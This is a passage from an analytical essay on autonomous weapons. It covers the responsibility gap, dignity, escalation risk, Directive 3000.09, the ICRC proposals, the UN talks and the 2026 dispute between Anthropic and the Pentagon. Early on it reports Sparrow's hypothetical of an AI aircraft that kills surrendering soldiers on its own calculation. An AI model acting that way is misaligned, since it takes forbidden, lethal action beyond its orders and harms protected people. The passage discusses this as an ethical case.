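Sparrow also rejects the argument that civilians would choose the machines. Their choice would be between two ways of being attacked, possibly in a war they did nothing to cause, so he regards their consent as coerced. Simpson and Müller compare the weapons to a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam might collapse, but the villagers are still safer with it. In war, however, the army that offers the protection also causes the danger. Sparrow's objection shows that the civilians' preference can't justify attacking their country, but an army with another justification for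 fighting, such as defence against an invasion, may still have to consider their preference about how it fights.

### Who would answer for a wrongful death?

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that killing them would frighten other enemies. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow can't find anyone to put on trial for the aircraft's attack.

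The programmers may have warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong people. If it learns from experience, it will also do things they could neither predict nor control, so Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander seems easier to blame, since an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more the machine chooses, the less the commander controls and the less fair it is to punish him. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer. If it could, it would deserve moral concern, and sending it into battle would be no better than sending a soldier.

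Sparrow thinks this rules the weapons out, because the least we owe our enemies is that someone accept responsibility for killing them. If nobody does, he says, we treat them "like vermin". Their families are also entitled to know who killed them and why, and courts can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had earlier used the term "responsibility gap" for situations like this, where nobody can be held responsible for what a machine does.

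Sparrow's closest comparison for an autonomous weapon is a child soldier. A child with a rifle acts too independently for the commander to control, yet isn't mature enough to take the blame. Simpson and Müller draw the opposite lesson from the same example. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and Kony and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children committed. An adult who gives a learner the car keys and lets him drive off alone is responsible for what follows because the learner isn't ready. An army that sends out a machine it can't trust is negligent in the same way.

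This is a good reply when the army has been reckless, but a weaker one when the government has set a strict standard, engineers have met it, commanders have followed the instructions, and the weapon still kills one of the two people per 100 attacks. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for that death. Somebody could still owe compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect of a drug that is worth selling.

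Human soldiers also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. Investigators found no culpable conduct by the captain of the Vincennes, for example. So such deaths would be a reason to prefer soldiers only if the machine caused many more of them than soldiers do. In the hypothetical army, the machine causes only a third as many wrongful deaths overall.

A known error rate also makes it easier to hold commanders responsible. A commander can't predict which attack will go wrong, but after enough testing he orders 100 attacks knowing that they will wrongfully kill about two people. Sparrow's objection depends heavily on the machine being unpredictable, so better evidence would weaken it. In 2016, Sparrow acknowledged that his earlier argument probably assumed a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons would have. He thought some would have no agency and would only carry out the intentions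 of whoever launched them.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further, arguing that Sparrow's view is incoherent because it treats the machine as making real decisions but not as responsible for them. Others have tried to fill the responsibility gap by changing who can be responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes seriously the idea that the robots themselves could be. A simpler solution is for a senior officer to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Punishing someone for what he didn't control is usually unfair, but it is less unfair if he agreed to it beforehand.

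None of this guarantees that a victim's family gets anything. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* warns that autonomous weapons threaten the right to a remedy as well as the right to life. Safer weapons wouldn't solve that problem, but a law might, if it made the state compensate its weapons' victims without proof of fault, as the keeper of a driverless car must in Germany. States have less reason to do this for foreigners who can't vote. That is a serious political obstacle, but it doesn't mean a machine could never be allowed to decide whom to kill.

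### Does it matter why the trigger is pulled?

Even if someone takes responsibility, the machine still doesn't understand what it is doing. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that this makes it wrong to let a machine decide to kill, even if its decisions are as good as a person's, because anyone who takes a life has to do it for the right reasons and a machine has no reasons of its own.

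Their main example, quoted at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki 2021), is a sociopath who joins the army of a country under attack. He obeys the laws of war and kills many enemy soldiers, but their suffering means nothing to him. They argue that if it would be wrong to send him to war, it would also be wrong to send a machine. But they accept that other considerations could outweigh this objection, for instance if the machine made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

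Real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. Some kill out of anger, revenge or racism. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a machine that can't act for a wrong reason is preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for a right one but might not. Only an army of ideal soldiers would have the advantage that Purves and his colleagues describe.

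Dombrovszki replies instead that the commander's reasons are the ones that count, since soldiers follow orders. This is less convincing, because an order to guard a road doesn't settle whether to shoot the next driver. The soldier has to decide that, and he needs his own reasons to do so.

People living near the fighting would probably care more about what a soldier does than why he does it. Given a choice between a sociopath who reliably spares civilians and a well-meaning soldier who kills three times as many by mistake, most would surely choose the sociopath. Although motives matter a great deal in judging a soldier's character, they seem to matter less in deciding whom to send.

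Motives could change the number of deaths in one way. A soldier may hold fire on an enemy whom the law allows him to kill, perhaps because the man is washing in a river or is obviously terrified. A machine that applied the law perfectly would kill him. That death wouldn't count among the two wrongful deaths per 100 attacks, because it would be lawful. An army could measure how often soldiers show this kind of mercy and program a machine to hold fire in some of the same cases, so this part of the objection might be answerable with evidence.

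Purves and his colleagues also consider whether their argument condemns driverless cars, which sometimes make decisions that affect who lives. They say it might not, because cars, unlike weapons, aren't built for killing and would face a lethal decision only rarely. Dombrovszki believes that only the accidental killing of civilians should count against the weapon, and he thinks the difference in frequency is then small. Purves and his colleagues ultimately accept that the argument may apply to both cars and weapons. They want any machine that makes life-and-death decisions to meet "a high bar", and say that perhaps none could.

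That conclusion is hard to accept for cars with a record like Waymo's. Few people would accept human drivers' higher crash rate just so that whoever brakes does it for the right reasons. If reasons matter so little on the road, they would have to matter much more when the aim is to kill in order to outweigh a threefold reduction in wrongful deaths in war. Purves and his colleagues probably think they do, but we couldn't tell from any record of crashes or attacks whether they are right.

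### Is death by machine an indignity?

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and then the United Nations expert on extrajudicial executions, said in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore have no power of life and death over people (JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013). He raised this concern even about machines that would save lives on average. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified in that case, and that no software can do this for them.

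Sparrow's version relies on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person. Anything we intentionally do to him should express an attitude towards him, and he should be able to recognise that it is directed at him. Even a soldier who shoots an enemy can meet this requirement, because he has judged the enemy to be a fighter and not a bystander. When a machine selects the enemy as a target, nobody has made that judgement.

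But armies already kill many people whom nobody has considered individually. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away usually does not know who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Artillery crews seldom see the people they hit. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, write that critics have struggled to explain why death by machine should be morally different from death by a human combatant. There also seems to be little dignity in being killed because a frightened 19-year-old soldier mistook you for a bomber.

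Sparrow accepts much of this. He writes that if the machine is only a tool, the officer who launches it may have the same relationship to its victims as one who launches a missile. But he adds that many people are also uneasy about mines and long-range killing, so the comparison doesn't entirely favour the machine.

The comparison suggests that the objection is strongest where a machine would replace a soldier who meets people face to face. A man who drops his rifle in front of a soldier, or holds up a child, has a chance of being recognised as someone who shouldn't die. He has no such chance against an artillery shell, so he loses nothing if a machine replaces it. But if a machine replaces the soldier at a checkpoint, the man may lose his only opportunity to appeal to another person, even though better sensors could recognise more surrenders.

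Sparrow's second argument depends on convention. Mutilating enemy corpses causes the dead no pain, yet almost everyone regards it as a war crime because it expresses contempt. Societies partly decide what expresses contempt. Sparrow cites an opinion survey that found widespread hostility to letting robots kill people. If most people see death by robot as treating the victim like vermin, he argues, then sending the robot shows disrespect even if the sender means none. In a later rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), he explains why he doesn't rest the case on accuracy. Even anti-personnel mines can be harmless to civilians if the minefield is marked and fenced, so a weapon's failure to tell people apart can't easily show that it is evil in itself.

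Simpson and Müller expect the revulsion to fade. People distrusted supermarket self-service checkouts at first and then got used to them, and nobody now considers artillery more insulting than a sword. The prediction may be right, although people use checkouts every week and would seldom meet an autonomous weapon. Later surveys could test it.

A more serious weakness in Sparrow's comparison with corpses is that leaving a corpse alone kills nobody, while refusing to use the weapon leads to four more deaths in every 100 attacks. The people who die are civilians, killed because soldiers are less accurate. The refusal protects the dignity of the enemy fighter, who is spared a death that he and others would find degrading but may well die anyway. Someone who thinks a machine may never treat anyone as a target will accept the civilian deaths, but for anyone else, a convention seems too weak to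 justify them.

### What if attacks become easier?

The comparison so far assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. But an army that can attack more cheaply may attack more often, and as with driverless cars, the extra use can cancel out a lower error rate.

| | Attacks | Wrongful deaths per 100 attacks | Total wrongful deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 6 | 60 |
| Weapon, same number of attacks | 1,000 | 2 | 20 |
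| Weapon, three times as many | 3,000 | 2 | 60 |
| Weapon, five times as many | 5,000 | 2 | 100 |

Tripling the number of attacks would cancel the benefit. It would also triple the deaths of enemy soldiers, many of whom may be conscripts, if each attack killed as many of them as before. This is less of a worry with cars because people have only so many places to go and so many hours to travel. Only money, weapons and restraint limit the number of attacks, and autonomous weapons could loosen all three limits.

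Governments may also start more wars. Sparrow expects leaders to use force more readily when none of their own soldiers will be killed, and to take more risks in peacetime when no pilot is in danger. He acknowledges that remotely piloted drones have the same effect. But drones need pilots and satellite links, which limit how many an army can fly at once. Letting the machine decide removes those limits, so delegation increases the danger beyond what remote control alone creates.

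Dombrovszki replies that this objection would count against almost every advance in military technology. Gunpowder, steel ships and nuclear weapons all gave some countries an advantage that might have tempted them into unjust wars. He is right that the objection isn't unique to autonomous weapons, but it could still be correct, and a government could consistently oppose several technologies for the same reason. A better reply is that making force less risky for soldiers could sometimes do good, since a country that wouldn't risk its soldiers to stop a massacre abroad might send machines.

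More wars would be a particular problem for Simpson and Müller's argument. Their first condition compares the machine with soldiers fighting in its place. If the government wouldn't have sent soldiers, civilians would have faced no risk from that war, so any chance that the weapon wrongfully kills them increases their risk. Simpson and Müller call the danger of easier wars "serious" but do not resolve it.

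Speed could make a crisis worse. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that combat would eventually move too fast for people to make decisions. Once one country had weapons that could fire without human approval, every other country would have a strong incentive to drop it too. Two such forces on either side of a border might exchange several rounds of fire before anyone could explain that the first shot was a mistake. Even weapons that rarely made mistakes could contribute to a war that neither government wanted.

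A weapon that makes few mistakes in one army's hands may also make more in another's. The careful army's two deaths per 100 attacks depend partly on its rules about when the machine may fire. Another army could buy the same machine, lower the certainty required before it fires, and use it in a crowded town. Unlike a driverless taxi company, a seller has little control over where the customer uses the weapon.

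The most dangerous buyer of such a weapon might be a ruler who wants to use it at home. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, warned that states could use such weapons against domestic enemies and demonstrators. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs many of them to obey. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Soldiers often obey such orders, as they did in Beijing in 1989, so their ability to refuse is an unreliable protection, but machines would remove it altogether. Simpson and Müller list this loss among the objections their argument doesn't answer.

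Greater accuracy makes this danger worse. A weapon that finds every protester on a ruler's list and harms nobody else has made no errors by the ruler's standard. Dombrovszki argues that the risk of states breaking the rules on using these weapons is a self-defeating reason to oppose them, since the same states might also ignore a ban. That is a fair criticism of anyone who expects every state to obey a ban, but a ban could still make the weapons rarer and harder to buy, even if some rulers got them.

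Better evidence could settle much of this, but it would have to be about governments. Researchers could study whether countries with more autonomous weapons fight more often, or whether armies increase their attacks after buying them. Unfortunately, much of that evidence would be available only after the weapons had spread.

### How far does the comparison with driving go?

Dombrovszki accuses philosophers of a double standard. They treat malfunctions, hacking and uncertainty about who is responsible as problems to solve in driverless cars, but as reasons to ban autonomous weapons. He has a point about those three problems, which arise for any complicated machine, but the differences between driving and killing are more important.

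| | Driving | Killing in war | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm an accident or the aim? | An accident | The aim, when the weapon works | Defeats it |
| Have the people at risk consented? | Partly, through laws and shared benefits | Enemy civilians have not | Weakens it |
| Can someone stop the machine and undo the damage? | Companies can withdraw a fleet, though deaths are permanent | Armies may not be able to stop in battle, and a mistake can start a wider war | Weakens it |
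| Is anyone trying to make it fail? | Rarely | Constantly | Weakens it |
| Do people agree on what an error is? | Mostly | Sometimes for identifying targets, seldom for proportionality | Defeats it where proportionality is at stake |

A lower error rate is close to the whole moral case for driverless cars, because the harm they do comes from errors. A weapon's error rate covers only the people who shouldn't have been killed, and a weapon that never made a mistake would still kill people. Whether those intended targets should be killed depends on whether the war is just and the attack is necessary. Dombrovszki answers that enemy fighters are legitimate targets in a just war, so only the mistakes count. But both sides usually believe their war is just, and a weapon that makes no mistakes works equally well for whichever side owns it.

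Because of this difference, showing that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers isn't enough to show that it should decide whom to kill. Its defenders need a further argument, which defenders of driverless cars don't need. This doesn't prove that a person should decide instead, since soldiers can serve an unjust war too.

Civilians' lack of consent is a weaker objection to autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller imagine a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only toads have cars, and the rats, moles and badgers are always pedestrians, who haven't agreed to the danger and gain nothing from it. Civilians whose enemy has autonomous weapons are in roughly the same position. Pedestrians in Phoenix are better off, because they can ride in the driverless taxis and vote for the officials who regulate them. Still, if the weapon lowers the civilians' risk in a war that would happen anyway,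 they do gain something, and their lack of a vote is a reason to demand a larger safety margin.

Once a fault is found, further deaths are easier to prevent on the road than in war. Waymo could suspend its freeway rides while it worked on a fault, and the main cost was lost business. An army that found a fault mid-battle might lose by switching its weapons off, so it would be tempted to leave them on. Commanders could reduce the problem by limiting each weapon to a small area and a few hours.

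The presence of an enemy mainly makes evidence of a weapon's low error rate less reliable. If enemies learn to fool the weapon, wrongful deaths may rise from two per 100 attacks to ten by the following month. That is a strong reason to keep testing and to doubt that the low rate will last, but it wouldn't be an objection to a weapon whose rate did stay low.

The disagreement about errors is more fundamental. Someone had to decide which deaths were wrongful before anyone could say that soldiers caused six and the machine two. A careful investigation might settle that question when a fisherman was mistaken for a fighter, but people who know all the facts can still disagree about whether an attack was proportionate. Until they agree, there is no error rate to compare, and choosing a machine because it makes fewer errors means choosing the values of whoever wrote its rules.

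Some weapons avoid most of these problems. Many warships carry a gun, the Phalanx, that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. It aims at objects rather than people, a miss is obvious, and a sailor would often be too slow to fire it. It can still hit a friendly aircraft, so crews need rules about when to switch it on. In most other respects it is more like a car's automatic emergency brake than a machine that searches a town for people to kill.

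## Do the rules on autonomous weapons depend on error rates?

The rules on autonomous weapons mostly don't depend on error rates, at least not in numerical terms. Britain plans to hold driverless cars to the standard of a careful and competent driver, but no treaty compares an autonomous weapon with a soldier or limits how many mistakes it may make. Armies would still find some rules easier to satisfy if the weapons made fewer mistakes. Other rules, including some proposed by the Red Cross, would forbid even a weapon that never hit the wrong person.

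### What the law of war requires

Four duties matter most for autonomous weapons. Their main modern source is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States never ratified, though it accepts many of the same rules.

- **Distinction.** Armies may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality.** They may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage.
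- **Precautions.** People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong.
- **Review.** A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

Under these rules, whether an attack is lawful depends largely on what the people responsible knew and expected when they launched it. Aiming an attack at civilians is therefore a crime even if it misses. But an attack can kill ten civilians without breaking the law, as the Air Force's inspector general concluded about the Kabul strike.

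An error rate matters as evidence of what a commander should have expected. If he sends out a weapon he knows targets a civilian in one attack out of three, he can't claim he didn't expect civilian deaths. The duty to take precautions could also favour using a machine. If an army owned an autonomous weapon that made a third as many mistakes as its soldiers, it might have to explain why it sent the soldiers.

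Meeting the duty to review weapons also requires test results, because reviewers need to know whether a weapon can hit a specific target and whether its users can limit its effects. Finding this out may take time for software whose mistakes vary from place to place. *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, from ExecutiveGov, reports that in September 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Most of those weapons attack objects, so the risk is smaller than for weapons that target people.

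### Must a person make the judgement?

Lawyers disagree about whether a machine that reliably produced lawful results would satisfy these rules. The Pentagon's law of war manual says that the rules bind people, and that a weapon doesn't have to make legal determinations. On this view, a commander may use an autonomous weapon if he has good grounds to expect it to attack only lawful targets, and a better record for the weapon strengthens those grounds.

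The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, also starts from the principle that the rules bind people, and infers that people must make the judgements the rules call for. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. It is hard to see how that person could have judged whether the attack was proportionate.

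Both sides want a human judgement but disagree about how specific it must be. Suppose a commander activates a weapon for one hour to attack tanks in an empty valley. He has judged the attack about as well as an officer who orders an artillery barrage. If he instead leaves the weapon on for a week, refugees might enter the valley on the third day. If the machine recognises them and does not fire on them, it has produced the right result, which may be enough for the Pentagon's lawyers. The ICRC could still object that nobody had judged the attacks it made after the refugees arrived.

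Opponents of the weapons also cite the Martens clause, an old provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. If the clause forbids machines to kill people, a lower error rate would not make the weapons legal. But governments dispute whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself. The International Court of Justice considered it in 1996 and still declined to rule that nuclear weapons are illegal in every case.

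### The American directive

American policy is in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), says that designs must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 the United States told other governments that no fixed level of judgement is appropriate for every weapon, and that computers may perform some functions better than people. The required amount of human judgement could therefore shrink as machines improve.

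The directive's testing rules deal with several problems that also arise in measuring the safety of driverless cars. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and before use in the field, and again if the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. An under secretary oversees work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive gives no figure.

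Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack don't need the senior approvals if a person supervises them and they target objects rather than people, as the Phalanx gun does.

The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense when it came out. It sets tests that an autonomous weapon must pass before an army can field it, and a good enough weapon could pass them. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns about such weapons.

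In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline and called for annual reviews after that. It also called for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The deadline passed in early September, and there appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the update. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, had written to Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision that cut testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

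The Pentagon had already revised its guidance on choosing targets in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the unpublished document says American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems". It cites the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI. For those reasons, an army might hand over the decision even if machines made more mistakes than people. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

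Rules that depend on testing also need someone to keep collecting results. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the 10 didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Not all the projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, the Pentagon would have trouble noticing that a weapon's error rate had risen.

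### What the Red Cross would ban

In May 2021 the ICRC proposed new binding rules that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest.

| Proposal | Main reason | Would a lower error rate be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Reliability | No, unless people could also predict the remaining errors |
| Ban weapons that target people | Ethics, with some doubt about whether machines can tell who is protected | No |
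| Limit the targets, area, duration and situations for all others, and require human supervision | Both | It could justify looser limits, but not the removal of supervision |

A weapon that makes more mistakes might still be safer in practice if commanders can predict when they will happen. Suppose one weapon makes two mistakes in every 100 attacks, and nobody can tell when. Another makes four, but only when buses are nearby. Commanders could avoid almost all of the second weapon's mistakes by keeping it away from roads. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots, no firm commitment* (2026) quotes the ICRC contrasting autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable.

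The ban on targeting people would still apply even if the machines improved. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR (2026) that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

However, the ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on some military objects, and many of those have people inside. A machine would be allowed to destroy a tank and kill its crew of four, but not to shoot a soldier standing next to it. If the objection is to letting a machine choose to kill, the crew seem to have as much claim to protection as the soldier. The distinction between people and objects makes more sense if the concern is reliability, because a tank is easier to recognise than a fighter and can't be a civilian. So accuracy probably matters more to the ICRC's proposal than its language about ethics suggests.

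### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. Its 1996 protocol on mines sets maximum failure rates. If an army scatters anti-personnel mines by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. More reliable mines can meet these limits, but the protocol on blinding lasers bans weapons designed to blind people permanently, however accurate they are.

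A 2025 draft of possible rules on autonomous weapons would have forbidden weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and control. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on targets, area and duration where necessary. It had no general ban on targeting people, so it was closer to the American view than the ICRC's proposal was. Anews reports that by November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding.

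Most governments want binding rules. The UN General Assembly can't impose them, but it passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023, 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. Russia voted against all three, and the United States voted against the 2025 resolution. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a call for negotiations, according to an ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

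The convention's review conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to begin negotiating binding rules. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, NPR reports, and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. Israel also opposed the push for binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

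In 2022, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by a set of features that included having no way to stop an attack once it had begun. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would probably not affect most planned systems.

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Early on November 21 the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The agreement leaves open whether any accord will be binding.

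Any rule from these talks that depends on reliability will be hard to check. Inspectors can test the mine rule by leaving a batch of mines in a field for 120 days. But an autonomous weapon's mistakes depend on who is nearby and what the enemy does, and armies keep their test results secret. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be simpler to state, but a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into a forbidden one without changing its appearance.

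### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon also argued about autonomous weapons with its supplier Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance.

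Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement in February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but wrote that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability. He also argued that the weapons needed oversight and safeguards that didn't yet exist.

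Better models would remove the objection about reliability, and better institutions could remove the one about oversight. Amodei didn't claim that machines should never be allowed to decide to kill, so his position is much closer to Directive 3000.09 than to the ICRC's proposed ban. But he gave no error rate at which Anthropic would change its position.

The Pentagon's public case was mainly about who should decide. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it wouldn't let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes this as a blacklisting. Anthropic sued, but an appeals court has upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline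 in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

The Pentagon is reasonably concerned that a supplier could withdraw a system in the middle of a war, and in a June memorandum Trump told agencies to make sure that no company can. But "any lawful use" doesn't settle the question of autonomous weapons, because neither the law of war nor the directive bans them outright. If the Pentagon didn't want such weapons, Anthropic's limit would hardly have constrained it in the short term. If it later wants them, the company that built the model may know more than the Pentagon about how the model fails.

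### Nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to ruling out delegation in decisions about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress made it American policy that AI shouldn't compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. None of these commitments includes an exception for a sufficiently accurate machine. Russia hasn't publicly joined them.

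The American, British and French wording includes the information that leads to a decision, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. A president who had five minutes to respond to a false warning from a machine would still make the decision, but the machine's error could determine what he decided.

Someone who cares only about errors could also support an absolute rule here, because no one could collect the evidence to justify an exception. Suppose a machine checks for a nuclear attack 1,000 times a day and wrongly launches missiles once in a billion checks. Over 50 years it would make about 18 million checks, with a 1.8% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate was no higher than that, using the same formula as for road deaths, it would have to make about 3 billion checks without a false launch:

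$$\frac{3 \text{ billion checks}}{1{,}000 \text{ checks per day}} = 3 \text{ million days} \approx 8{,}200 \text{ years}$$

Engineers could run the checks faster in a simulation, but they would have to assume that they had thought of every kind of false alarm. Sunlight on clouds set off a false alarm in Stanislav Petrov's warning system, and the engineers who built it apparently hadn't anticipated that.
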